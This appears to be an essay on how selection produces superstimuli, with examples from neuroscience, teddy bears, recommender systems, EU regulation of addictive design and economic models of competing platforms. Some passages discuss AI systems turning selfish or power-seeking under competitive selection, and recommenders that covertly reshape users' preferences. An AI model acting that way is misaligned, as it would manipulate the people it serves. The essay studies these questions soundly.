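The winning pictures were unrealistic. For one neuron that responded most strongly to monkeys among natural photographs, the winner was repeatedly a brown shape topped by a pinkish blob with dark spots. Ponce and colleagues suggest that such pictures may exaggerate a feature beyond anything the animal would normally see, much as the striped rod may exaggerate a bill.

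The researchers supplied variation and a score, and selection produced the blob without anyone needing to know in advance what the neuron responded to. They did intend to find strong stimuli, though, so the experiment shows only that the *content* of a superstimulus can surprise the people who set up the selection. It also doesn't show an effect on behaviour, since the monkeys were only keeping their eyes on a point, and nothing suggests that they would have sought out the blob. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, found some related evidence in humans. When they scanned people's brains, two areas, one associated with faces and one with bodies, responded more to synthetic pictures than to the best natural ones. However, they made their pictures with a model of the brain's responses and didn't evolve them over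 generations.

### Who chose the baby-faced bear?

Early teddy bears had long snouts and low foreheads, like real bears. In 1985 Robert Hinde and L. A. Barden measured 15 teddy bears made between 1903 and 1985, all from a British exhibition, and reported that the faces had become more like babies' faces. Lorenz had argued that a high forehead, big low-set eyes and round cheeks trigger care in adults, so the teddy bear looked like a superstimulus that had evolved through shoppers' choices.

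In *The survival of the cutest*, Morris, Reddy and Bunting (1995) tested whether teddy bears became more babyish because children prefer them that way. They offered bears to children aged four, six and eight. The six- and eight-year-olds preferred the baby-featured bears, but the four-year-olds did not. Morris and colleagues concluded that young children, for whom people supposedly buy the bears, had not driven the change.

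Elster's demand is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. "Bears have baby faces because baby faces please small children" relies on a benefit that doesn't exist, so no feedback loop can run through it. A loop through adults is more plausible. If parents and grandparents pick the cuter bear, the shop reorders it and the maker bases next year's bear on it. None of them needs to intend a trend. But this is an inference from who usually pays, because the experiment tested only children. Older children who ask for a particular bear may also have played a part.

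The trend is weaker than it first appeared. In *Did Teddy Bears Culturally Evolve to Be Cuter?*, Borredon, Bulamac and colleagues (2025) measured 250 bears from eight manufacturers, dating from the 1900s to the 1980s, after registering their predictions. Foreheads got higher and the eyes moved from above the middle of the face to below it, but the eyes did not get bigger and the heads did not get rounder. The correlation between forehead height and date was 0.25, compared with 0.59 in Hinde and Barden's sample.

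Borredon and colleagues suggest that the older sample may have consisted of bears that people had liked enough to keep and exhibit. Their own sample came from collectors' books, museums and auction sites, and may have the same problem. If people threw away the less appealing bears of every decade, the surviving bears reflect what collectors like as well as what makers produced. They also suggest that exaggerating cute features stops being appealing beyond a certain point. Head roundness may have reached that point before the first bears in the sample were made, much as the gull chicks' pecking peaked at a rod of medium thickness.

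Even the rising forehead could have been designed rather than blindly selected. Hinde and Barden thought that makers were aware of what the market favoured, and Borredon and colleagues mention that Disney's designers considered forehead height "very important" in their characters. A toymaker who knew that buyers preferred high foreheads could have drawn them deliberately. Telling the two explanations apart would require the makers' sales records and design notes. Selection would explain most of the rise if makers tried foreheads of all heights and dropped those that sold badly, while deliberate design would explain most of it if nearly every new toy had a higher forehead than the last.

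### Picking the best of a thousand

These cases show that selection can exaggerate a stimulus. Whether it also makes the stimulus worse for people is a separate question, which a small calculation with hypothetical numbers can help clarify.

Suppose that an item's engagement score is

*E* = *V* + *X*,

where *V* is user value and *X* is how far the item exaggerates a cue. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0, but *V* has a standard deviation of 1 and *X* has a standard deviation of 2. Exaggeration therefore accounts for most of the differences in engagement. Someone scores 1,000 items and keeps the one with the highest *E*.

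The best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. If *V* and *X* are independent, *E* has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so the winner scores about 7.2. Because *V* accounts for a fifth of the variance, it contributes on average a fifth of that score, or about 1.4, and *X* contributes the other 5.8.

This winner is hugely exaggerated but also clearly better than the average item, so even a poor proxy has improved what users get. Choosing directly by *V* would have given them a still better item, worth about 3.2.

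If exaggerated items tend to be less valuable, selection can do worse than picking an item at random. With a correlation of −0.6 between *V* and *X*, the variance of *E* is 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6, and the winner's expected *V* is about −0.4.

| Correlation of *V* and *X* | Winner's *X*, best of 1,000 | Winner's *V*, best of 1,000 | Winner's *V*, best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
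| −0.5 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.6 | 5.6 | −0.4 | −0.6 |

Selecting on *E* lowers value only if the correlation is below −(standard deviation of *V*)/(standard deviation of *X*), which here is −0.5. If exaggeration varied ten times as much as value, a correlation just below −0.1 would be enough. If the two varied equally, no correlation would be low enough. Choosing from more items moves value further in the same direction, as the last column shows.

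Premise 4 therefore has to be stronger than it seems. It holds that, beyond some point, adding exaggeration raises the response more easily than adding value does. But when the two vary independently, the winner is still better than average, even though exaggeration accounts for most of the response. For selection to make products worse, more exaggeration has to mean less value. Sometimes it does: sugar takes up room in a cereal that fibre could have had, and an afternoon spent on a video's thumbnail leaves less time for the video. The trade-off may also appear late, once makers have run out of ways to increase one without reducing the other. But a film can have both a gripping trailer and a good script, and how often exaggeration and value conflict has to be measured.

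In the −0.6 case, value still raises engagement, because adding a unit of *V* to any item adds a unit to its score. In Sober's terms, there is selection for value, but the selected items are low in value because the low-value items are usually the exaggerated ones. A firm could therefore show truthfully that quality helps its products succeed while its selection process makes them worse.

The winner in the independent case could still capture people, good as it is, because its *X* is 5.8.

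### When the selector has foresight

Boudry and Friederich argue that the effects of selection depend on who or what is doing the selecting. They were replying to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, who argued that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and so make them selfish and power-hungry. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. Blind selection tends to favour selfish animals because animals that look after themselves usually leave more offspring. Dogs evolved by selection too, but people decided which dogs bred, and they mostly wanted gentle ones. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and they think current AI systems are domesticated in the same way, because people decide which versions to develop and release.

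Their general point also applies to feeds and games. Knowing that a product went through selection tells you little about it until you know the selection criterion and who applied it. When someone with foresight did the choosing, it is also misleading to describe the product as having schemed its way into people's lives. Boudry and Friederich make this point about cocker spaniels. Breeders select for floppy ears because they like them, so it is misleading to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing such ears.

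The reassuring part of their argument carries over less well. Developers generally don't want a selfish AI system, so they have a reason to select against selfishness. But a firm that earns money from every extra minute of use may well want a product that is harder to put down. A foresighted selector protects users only if it wants what is good for them. Boudry and Friederich themselves stress that domesticated doesn't mean safe, since people have also bred dogs to fight.

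They also give examples of competition making products safer, such as aviation. Passengers care about crashes, investigators study each one, and Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. An unwanted hour on a phone is much harder to notice, and harder still to blame on a particular company, so buyers are less likely to select against products that cause it.

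People also select with varying degrees of foresight. Boudry and Friederich contrast people who deliberately steer their traditions with people who copy songs, beliefs and habits from each other without much thought. They argue that such copying can spread things that work against the people who copy them, including addictions, superstitions and tunes that get stuck in the head. Even deliberate selectors often don't understand what they are changing. Breeders trying to improve the potato sometimes got poisonous ones, because they chose among plants long before anyone knew how the plants' genes worked.

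## What it means to intend a superstimulus

A breeder who produced poisonous potatoes before anyone understood plant genes made an honest mistake. If he kept selling them after his own family fell ill, he still didn't want to poison anyone, but few people would call the next poisoning an accident. "Nobody intended it" is true in both cases. When people say it about social media feeds and games, they may also be describing either an honest mistake or something much worse, depending on what the makers aimed at, what they knew and what they could have found out.

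### Between aim and accident

Intending a superstimulus is also different from intending capture, and the dispute about online services is mostly about capture. A film editor who recuts a joke until test audiences laugh as loudly as possible may be aiming at a superstimulus, but she isn't aiming at capture.

Suppose a designer adds autoplay to a video app, so that the next video starts by itself, and many people then watch for longer than they would choose to on reflection. Her relation to that outcome could be any of these:

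1. *Aiming at capture.* She wants people to watch more than they would choose to, perhaps because the firm earns most from customers who can't stop.
2. *Aiming at engagement while foreseeing capture.* She wants people to watch more, and she is practically certain that much of the extra viewing will be unwanted.
3. *Taking a known risk.* She thinks autoplay may well capture people and launches it anyway, which a lawyer might call recklessness.
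4. *Failing to look.* She doesn't know that autoplay captures people, but a reasonable check would have told her. She may have been careless, or she may have preferred not to know.
5. *Being unable to know.* No check available to her at the time would have revealed the problem.

A designer who adds autoplay intends capture only if she aims at it, not if she merely foresees it. Suppose autoplay had raised viewing by the same amount, but everyone was glad of the extra videos. If she would still call it a complete success, she was aiming at viewing rather than capture. A casino host who sends free-play vouchers to gamblers who have just said they want to quit can't use this defense, because his plan depends on their doing what they would rather not do.

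People can describe their aims very narrowly, though, and philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Suppose an app's designer knows that nine in ten of the extra minutes people spend on it will be unwanted. She can still say that she aimed only to increase minutes, even though most of the increase she sought is unwanted time. Her claim that she didn't intend capture may be literally true, but it would matter little to someone who had lost an evening to the app.

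### Five cases

Suppose an engineer at a video platform has to raise average watch time. She tests twelve versions of the ranking software and keeps the one that scores highest. She is aiming at engagement, and the test doesn't measure capture, because it records minutes watched and not whether users would have wanted to limit them. If nobody at the firm has ever asked users about this, she is failing to look. If she has read the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, she knows that people overuse apps like hers, but not whether her new version makes the overuse worse. In that case she is taking a known risk but doesn't yet foresee a particular result.

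When a manager reads a study of harm and ships the product anyway, what he foresees depends on the study. Suppose his firm gave the feature to a random group of users, who then watched more than other users and were also willing to pay more for a limit on their viewing. If he ships after reading that, he foresees capture. If the study is a survey in which heavy users were less happy, he knows only of a risk, since unhappy people may use the app more. He may also have a decent reason to ship, because a feature that captures a few people can be very useful to many others. But if his bonus depends on the launch, he is a poor judge of whether the evidence is too weak to act on.

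A creator who copies whatever did well usually knows much less. He notices that videos with a shocked face on the thumbnail get more views, so he makes more of them, much as Darwin's dog owner changes a breed without meaning to. He can see how many people clicked and how long they stayed, but not whether they later regretted watching, and he may well have no way to find out. The platform could survey his viewers, so it has less of an excuse. Even when the creator has made an honest mistake, the company that promoted his video may have failed to check whether viewers regretted it.

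In a large firm, there may be nobody who knows what every team is doing. One team chooses watch time as the target, another writes the notifications, and a third discovers that many teenagers use the app at two in the morning but reports this only to the legal department. Each team can truthfully deny having planned to keep teenagers awake. The result does not prove that there was a secret plan, but it would be wrong to conclude that nobody is answerable, because somebody decided who would receive the research. If executives arranged never to hear such findings, their ignorance was deliberate, whereas they were merely careless if the report got lost in a company of 50,000 people.

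None of the five grades fits a learning algorithm. A recommender system trained on watch time adjusts its internal numbers until its recommendations produce more watch time, without any understanding of what users would choose on reflection. Even "being unable to know" doesn't fit, because that grade excuses people from blame, and an algorithm can't be blamed. The grades apply to the people who built the algorithm and chose its target.

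Those people often can't predict what the algorithm will favour, any more than the neuroscientists could have predicted the pinkish blob. But a firm that trains software to find the most gripping videos intends to show people gripping videos, even if it didn't intend any particular video to hold them for so long.

### Can a system manipulate without intent?

Critics of feeds often call them manipulative. The word usually suggests a manipulator with a plan, but an algorithm doesn't have a plan and an engineer may not have one either. Some recent accounts of manipulation don't require a plan.

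The philosopher Michael Klenk (2022) argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* that someone manipulates you if she aims to get you to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and doesn't care whether the method shows you any reasons you have for it. Suppose a friend wants you to apply for a job. If she tells you about the pay and the colleagues because she wants you to see why the job would suit you, she isn't manipulating you. If she makes you feel guilty because guilt works on you, she is manipulating you, even if the job is a good one, she wishes you no harm and you can see what she's doing.

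This describes much A/B testing fairly well. An engineer who keeps a streak counter because it raised return visits has chosen it for its effect, and the test didn't measure whether it gave users a good reason to return. On Klenk's account, she may be manipulating users even though she never intended to capture them.

But Klenk's account seems to cover too much. A restaurant owner who plays slow music so that diners will linger and order dessert doesn't care whether the music reveals a reason to have dessert. Most people would hesitate to call this manipulation, or would call it a very mild kind. Klenk could reply that it is mild manipulation and that not all manipulation is seriously wrong. But then calling a feed manipulative doesn't settle whether it does anything worse than the restaurant does. His account also requires an aim, so it fits the engineer more easily than the algorithm. A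 recommender "aims" at watch time only in the sense that a mousetrap aims at catching mice, and neither has any concern for reasons.

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted a definition of manipulation that could apply directly to software. They found that existing ideas of manipulation vary along four lines: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to change a person if the change would improve the score used to train the system. For example, a recommender might score better over a year if its user's tastes became narrower and easier to predict. Covertness is whether the person is unaware of the influence, and harm is whether it leaves her worse off.

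Intent is difficult to establish because a ranking program can't be questioned about it, so Carroll and colleagues look at behaviour. In their definition, a system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. In principle, an experimenter could train two recommenders that differ only in whether changing the user's tastes improves the recommender's score. If only the recommender with the incentive narrows people's tastes, it is acting as if it intended to. The definition doesn't require harm, so it also covers manipulation that benefits the person.

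Their definition may miss a good deal of capture, because capture can happen in the open. Someone who plays slot machines regularly knows that the casino wants him to stay, and people can understand their phone habits well and still overuse their apps. Users may not know which of their weaknesses the software has detected, but if that makes the influence covert, then so is the influence of almost every recommender, since few people know how any of them work. A simple system that predicts only the next click also wouldn't count as manipulative, because it has no incentive to change its user over the long run, but months of its recommendations might still leave her with a habit she doesn't want.

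### Laws that turn on effects

Legislators can act before philosophers agree on what counts as intending a superstimulus. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the "objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

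In February 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines that address the word "purposefully", which seems to require intention. Under these, the prohibition can apply when the system itself uses manipulative techniques, even if neither the company that built it nor the company that uses it meant it to. The system might have picked up these techniques from its training data, or learned them because human feedback rewarded them. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's courts may read the law differently. The Act's recitals also exclude distortion caused by factors outside the system that a company could not control or reasonably foresee.

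The requirement of significant harm keeps the prohibition narrow. A few unwanted minutes a day on a feed probably wouldn't qualify.

California's consumer privacy law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the "substantial effect of subverting or impairing user autonomy", decision-making or choice. Under the state's regulations, a firm's intent is a factor but isn't decisive. If a firm didn't intend the effect but learns of it and doesn't fix the interface, the interface may still be a dark pattern. Deliberate ignorance can also count against the firm. However, the definition wouldn't help someone who can't stop scrolling. It matters mainly for privacy choices, because an agreement that a firm obtains through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent.

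### TikTok, Instagram and Facebook

The EU's Digital Services Act goes further. Under Article 34, the largest online platforms must assess the systemic risks their services create, including risks to users' wellbeing, and under Article 35 they must reduce those risks. A platform can therefore break the law by failing to assess these risks, whatever its managers intended. When the Commission applied these articles to TikTok, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said the Act made platforms "responsible for the effects they can have on their users" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

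That first finding, of 6 February 2026, concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and TikTok's personalised recommender system. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not adequately assessed how these features could harm users and had "disregarded" signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also said that people could easily dismiss the app's screen-time tools and that its parental controls took time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them.

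A company that ignores signs of compulsive use has either failed to look into the risk or, worse, knowingly accepted it. TikTok's staff may have understood the night-time figures, or nobody may have studied them. The Commission doesn't need to establish which, since an inadequate assessment breaches the Act either way.

On 10 July 2026 the European Commission made a similar preliminary finding about Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Its complaint is again that the company disregarded available information, this time about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to compulsive use. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". Meta can examine the evidence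 and reply in writing. The Commission is separately investigating whether the two platforms' recommenders lead minors into long runs of similar and possibly harmful content.

The Commission reached a preliminary view on TikTok's rabbit holes on 6 November, again under Articles 34 and 35 (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). Someone who lingers on videos about sadness or weight loss gets more of them, which the Commission thinks can deepen anxiety or worsen an eating disorder. TikTok has a "not interested" button, but the algorithm gives more weight to how long people watch than to what they say they want less of, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok's 'For You' feed under scrutiny*. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find and test the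 algorithm regularly. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it already gives users direct control, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

A user who presses "not interested" on a video and then watches the next similar one to the end has given the software conflicting evidence about what she wants. Pressing the button probably comes closer to what she would choose on reflection, although people also press buttons on impulse.

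If a firm switches off autoplay but goes on selecting for watch time, the same process may well find another gripping feature. Ranking videos without using watch time would affect every video the feed chose from then on, and nobody would have to prove what the engineers intended. But unless TikTok also changed how it judges its A/B tests, it could still pick whichever version of the app kept people watching longest.

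These findings are all preliminary and may not survive in court. Julian Morgan, in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), supports action against addictive design but doubts that the Commission has a sound legal basis for it. The Digital Services Act doesn't define addictive design or mention infinite scroll or autoplay, so platforms can argue that they could not have foreseen a duty to switch these off. A company could make this argument even if it had understood exactly what its feed did to people, because the argument is only about what it could have known of the law. Morgan would prefer the Commission to issue guidelines first. He also notes that its case against X took about 17 months from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, the first TikTok decision would come in mid-2027 and the one on Meta's addictive design at the end of that year. Each company could be fined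 up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The companies could also settle by offering changes. In another part of its investigation, the Commission made promises from Meta binding on 30 November 2026, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. The promises cover how users report illegal content and appeal against moderation, not addictive design.

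### A proposed law on addictive design

The Commission may soon have clearer rules to apply. In September 2026 it proposed the KIDS Act, which covers minors, and on 11 November it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a general consumer law. These are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). The Digital Fairness Act would also ban all traders from using online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate" consumers, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

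Intent would matter even less under this proposal. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", so consumer law would cover a person's choice to keep scrolling as well as her choice to pay. According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, a breach of the specific rules on matters such as addictive features would be unfair in itself, so an authority wouldn't have to show a likely effect on the average consumer's decisions.

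Rules of this kind depend heavily on how they define an addictive feature. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects in ITIF (2026) that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television, and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. The point about books is fair if "excessive" just means a lot, but the test that Allcott and colleagues use for addictive features would exclude most novels and wouldn't require anyone to diagnose a disorder.

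Critics on the other side think the proposal is too weak, because it would leave addictive features on and give adults a way to turn them off. Kathleen Van Brempt, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, complained in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that this puts the responsibility back on users, when the apps are designed to undermine their choice. Her group wants the features off until a user explicitly agrees to them. The experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives her some support, since its participants had help setting their limits, and users would get no such help with an off switch in a settings menu.

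## Whether competition between firms favours superstimuli

A company that switched off autoplay on its video app might lose viewing time and advertising money to rivals that kept it, whereas a law can switch it off on every app at once. People who blame competition rather than executives usually have something like this in mind. Their explanation requires premises 4 and 5 to hold in real markets. At some point, exaggerating a cue must become a cheaper way to win customers than improving the product, and whatever punishes harmful products must be too weak to prevent this.

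### Profit without a plan

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, suggested explaining what firms do by looking at which ones survive, rather than by economists' usual assumption that managers maximise profit. He argued that managers can't maximise profit when they don't know how their decisions will turn out. Each decision could lead to a range of profits, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can tell which decision will earn the most. Competition still removes firms that make losses and leaves the profitable ones, whatever their owners were trying to do.

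He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look like shrewd planners even though they were just lucky.

A second example is closer to the dispute about apps. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour will still have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry will come to use less labour. By the same reasoning, a researcher could interview every game designer and find none who wants to keep players up at night, yet the industry could still drift towards games that do, as long as those games earn more.

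Alchian began with the extreme case, in which firms act at random, and then added the purpose he thought real firms have. Managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and some innovate by accident because they copy badly. He compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. He also stressed that a firm only has to beat its actual rivals, just as a runner can win a race in which everyone loafs. Markets may therefore stop well short of the strongest possible stimulus, as the DarwinTunes loops did.

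Copying is the weak point in this account. The economist Sidney Winter objected that rivals can't easily learn what to copy from a firm that succeeds without knowing why, and that selection is weak where there is little competition. Online services can see and imitate a rival's infinite scroll, but they can't see the settings of its recommender system.

According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's paper, evolutionary economists value the paper for reviving their approach, while mainstream economists treat it as a defence of profit maximisation. Neither reading has much to do with customers. If safe aircraft are profitable, their makers survive, and the same is true of compulsive games. Alchian's argument supports premise 3 for firms but does not settle premise 4.

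### Fish farms, coffee and heroin

Two popular essays go further and claim that the process tends to turn out badly. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) uses the name of a demon from an Allen Ginsberg poem to describe outcomes that everyone hates and nobody can escape alone. In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month if the water were clean. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so together they wipe out their profits. A filter that stops a farm's pollution costs $300 a month, so if everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. But a farmer who disconnects his filter while the others keep theirs earns $999, so others disconnect theirs too. Once 400 farmers have done so, each of them earns $600, less than the $700 they earned when everyone ran a filter.

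None of the farmers wanted a dirty lake, but each one who disconnected his filter knew he was polluting it. "Unintended" here therefore means foreseen and regretted. Competition gave each farmer a reason to pollute, and perhaps an excuse.

The fish farmers hurt each other, while the worry about superstimuli is that firms hurt their customers. Another of Alexander's examples, which the commentary *Moloch* takes up, fits that worry better. Coffee growers discover a pesticide that raises their yields but makes drinkers ill. The drinkers don't know about it, and the government hasn't regulated it yet. The most profitable way to grow coffee is then not quite the best one for customers, and growers who use the pesticide can undercut those who don't. Premise 5 holds in this example only as long as the pesticide's use stays secret.

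Secrecy isn't always necessary. In a passage that Exolymph (2016) reprinted, Alexander attributes Las Vegas to uneven regulation, people's habit of converging on the same place, and a quirk in the brain's reward circuits that makes slightly bad bets feel slightly good. He suggests that a planner who cared about people would have taught them to beware of the quirk. This may explain why there is a gambling city in a desert, but it doesn't explain any particular casino well, because somebody planned and paid for each one.

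In *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, Graham (2010) attributes superstimuli more to technology than to competition. He argues that heroin, spirits and cigarettes are milder things concentrated by ordinary technological progress, which makes things do more of what people want. That is good when people want to want the thing, as with more efficient solar cells, and bad when they don't. Societies eventually develop customs against new addictions, but with cigarettes this took about a century, and Graham expects new temptations to arrive faster than that. Avoiding new products wouldn't be enough either, because old ones change. He writes that the Internet became addictive while he was already using it.

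Berkun's reply to Graham's essay, also titled *The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, disagrees that technology is progress in itself. He argues that what matters is how people use it, since a person can build a house with a hammer or kill a neighbour with it. That is true of hammers, but they differ from products that firms revise every week to increase the hours people spend on them. The main weakness of Graham's essay is that it doesn't measure how addictive things are or how fast this is changing.

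The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller similarly argue that, in markets in general, customers' unexploited weaknesses attract sellers. Even if most sellers are scrupulous, one unscrupulous seller is enough to exploit a weakness. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka use the term "exploitative innovation" for efforts to profit from customers' mistakes instead of making a better product. Firms can usually do either, so the question is when exploitation is more profitable.

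### How a platform gains by being worse

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, answer that question for free services that live on advertising. In their model, a platform earns more the more attention it gets, and it chooses how addictive to be. A user gets utility *u*(*a*, *d*) from giving attention *a* to a platform with addictiveness *d*. Two assumptions define addictiveness:

- A higher *d* lowers *u* at every level of attention, so the platform is less worth joining.
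- A higher *d* raises the marginal utility of attention, ∂*u*/∂*a*, which is how much a little more attention adds. Once she has joined, she has more reason to stay.

A simple case is *u* = *v*(*a* − *d*), where *v* rises with attention but ever more slowly. The first *d* units of attention only bring the user to where she would have started if *d* were zero. For example, she might have formed a habit and need longer sessions to get the satisfaction that short ones used to give her. This is close to what Allcott and colleagues call an addictive feature, since she would choose in advance to be without it.

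The platforms move first and choose their addictiveness simultaneously. The user sees what they have chosen, then decides which platforms to join and how to divide her attention. She maximises

Σ *u*(*a*ₖ, *d*ₖ) − *C*(Σ *a*ₖ), subject to Σ *a*ₖ ≤ *A*,

where the sums run over the platforms she joins. *C* is the cost of attention, such as the work or other pleasures she gives up, and *A* is the most attention she has. She would rather join less addictive platforms, but among those she joins, she gives more attention to the more addictive ones.

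Each platform therefore raises its addictiveness until she is on the point of dropping it. With two platforms, both settle at the level *d*\* for which

2*u*(*A*₂/2, *d*\*) − *C*(*A*₂) = *u*(*A*₁, *d*\*) − *C*(*A*₁).

The left side is her payoff from using both platforms, with total attention *A*₂. The right side is her payoff from using only one, with attention *A*₁.

### A small numerical case

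Ichihashi and Kim draw their graphs with *u* = 1 − exp(−(*a* − *d*)) and *C* = 0.5*a*, which also work for a numerical example. If the user has only 0.5 units of attention, a monopolist with *d* = 0 already gets all of it, so it has nothing to gain from being addictive. The user's payoff is 0.143.

Now suppose there are two platforms, both with *d* = 0. She gives each 0.25 and her payoff rises to 0.192, because she likes variety. Then platform 1 raises its addictiveness to 0.05. She divides her attention so that a little more of it would be worth the same on either platform, which means *a*₁ − *d*₁ = *a*₂ − *d*₂, and so

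*a*₁ = (*A* + *d*₁ − *d*₂)/2 = (0.5 + 0.05)/2 = 0.275.

Platform 1 has gained 10%, all of it from its rival. Economists call this business stealing. The user's payoff falls to 0.153, but she won't drop platform 1, because using platform 2 alone would give her only 0.143. Platform 2 then does the same, and each is back to 0.25, so neither has gained anything. Her payoff has now fallen to about 0.112, less than under the monopoly. The platforms stop there because she would drop whichever one went further.

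The comparison changes when she has more attention to give.

| Attention available, *A* | Addictiveness, one platform | Addictiveness, two platforms | User's payoff, one platform | User's payoff, two platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.143 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

With *A* = 1, a monopolist can get more of the user's time by making its service more addictive, and it keeps doing so until the service is worth nothing to her. Two competing platforms can't become as addictive, because she could drop one and spend the time on the other. In this example, competition harms her if *A* is below about 0.81 and helps her just above that. With *A* = 2, she has time for everything she wants to do on both platforms, so she would gain nothing on one by dropping the other, and each behaves like a monopolist.

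Competition therefore does most harm when addictive features mainly move attention from one platform to another, and it can help when they mainly increase total attention. Having many platforms has much the same effect as having little attention to divide among them. Ichihashi and Kim show that if the first moments on a platform are valuable enough, for any fixed amount of attention there is some number of platforms beyond which competition makes the user worse off.

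The model also has a version of the problem at Alexander's lake. If addictive features are expensive enough to develop, the platforms would all earn more if they could agree to cap addictiveness. Ichihashi and Kim suggest that platforms might jointly let users hide likes or turn off infinite scroll. Unlike a lake, a user can refuse to take part, which keeps addictiveness from rising indefinitely.

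### What the model assumes

Ichihashi and Kim assume premise 4 in their model. They also solve a version in which the features that hold attention improve the service too, and in that version competition raises quality whatever the supply of attention. They have no data on which real features do both, and they leave that question to future research. Their definition of addictiveness doesn't mention exaggerated cues, and it would also cover a platform that demands personal data at sign-up and then uses them to make itself more useful.

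Some of these results depend on specific assumptions. The monopolist in the first row chooses *d* = 0 only because Ichihashi and Kim assume that it picks whichever of several equally profitable options is best for users. They don't need this assumption if making a platform addictive costs money. Competition also causes harm only if people use several platforms at once. If everyone could join only one, rivals would have to compete to be chosen and would all set addictiveness to zero.

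The firms in the model know exactly how users will respond, so they choose how addictive to be knowingly rather than through blind selection. "Platforms will strategically choose their addictiveness," Kim said in Culverhouse College of Business' *How Does Competition Interact with Addictive Social Media Platforms and Their Users?*. But Alchian's argument suggests that firms without this knowledge could end up in roughly the same place. If they varied their features at random and copied whichever version gained more of users' time, they too should drift towards the point where users begin to leave. The model therefore shows that the pressure can exist, but not whether real firms understand it.

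### Reputation, repeat custom and restraint

Economists generally expect reputation and repeat purchase to keep products decent. Someone who buys a bad toaster chooses another brand next time and tells her friends. In the model, the user's decision to join a platform has the same effect, and it works well because she knows in advance how addictive each platform is and how she will behave once she has joined. People in the phone experiment, by contrast, tended to underestimate their future use. A product that captures people also brings them back, so repeat custom is much better evidence of quality for toasters than for feeds. A teenager whose whole class is on a network may also be unable to leave, even if she knows all its faults.

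There is some demand for restraint, however. Participants in the same experiment valued keeping their app limits at an average equivalent to about $73 a year. If many people would really pay that, a firm could profit from selling limits. A platform that depends on advertising has a conflict of interest, because it loses revenue when users spend less time on it. That may be why TikTok's screen-time tools are so easy for users to dismiss, as the European Commission found. An independent seller has no such conflict, but it can help only people who have noticed the problem and looked for a solution.

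A rival platform could also advertise itself as less addictive. In the numerical case, a platform that stays at *d* = 0 while the other goes to 0.05 keeps 0.225 units of attention instead of 0.25, so it loses a tenth of its revenue. In stories like Alexander's, the virtuous firm tends to fail, but this one would survive unless its margins were thin. It can't easily profit from its restraint, though, because users are glad to have it on their phones but spend their time on the other platform.

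### Charging users and limiting use

Platforms might profit more from restraint if users paid a fee instead of watching advertisements. Ichihashi and Kim consider platforms that charge the same price however long users stay, and give Netflix and YouTube Premium as examples. Such platforms gain nothing from extra minutes of use, so in the model they set their addictiveness to zero.

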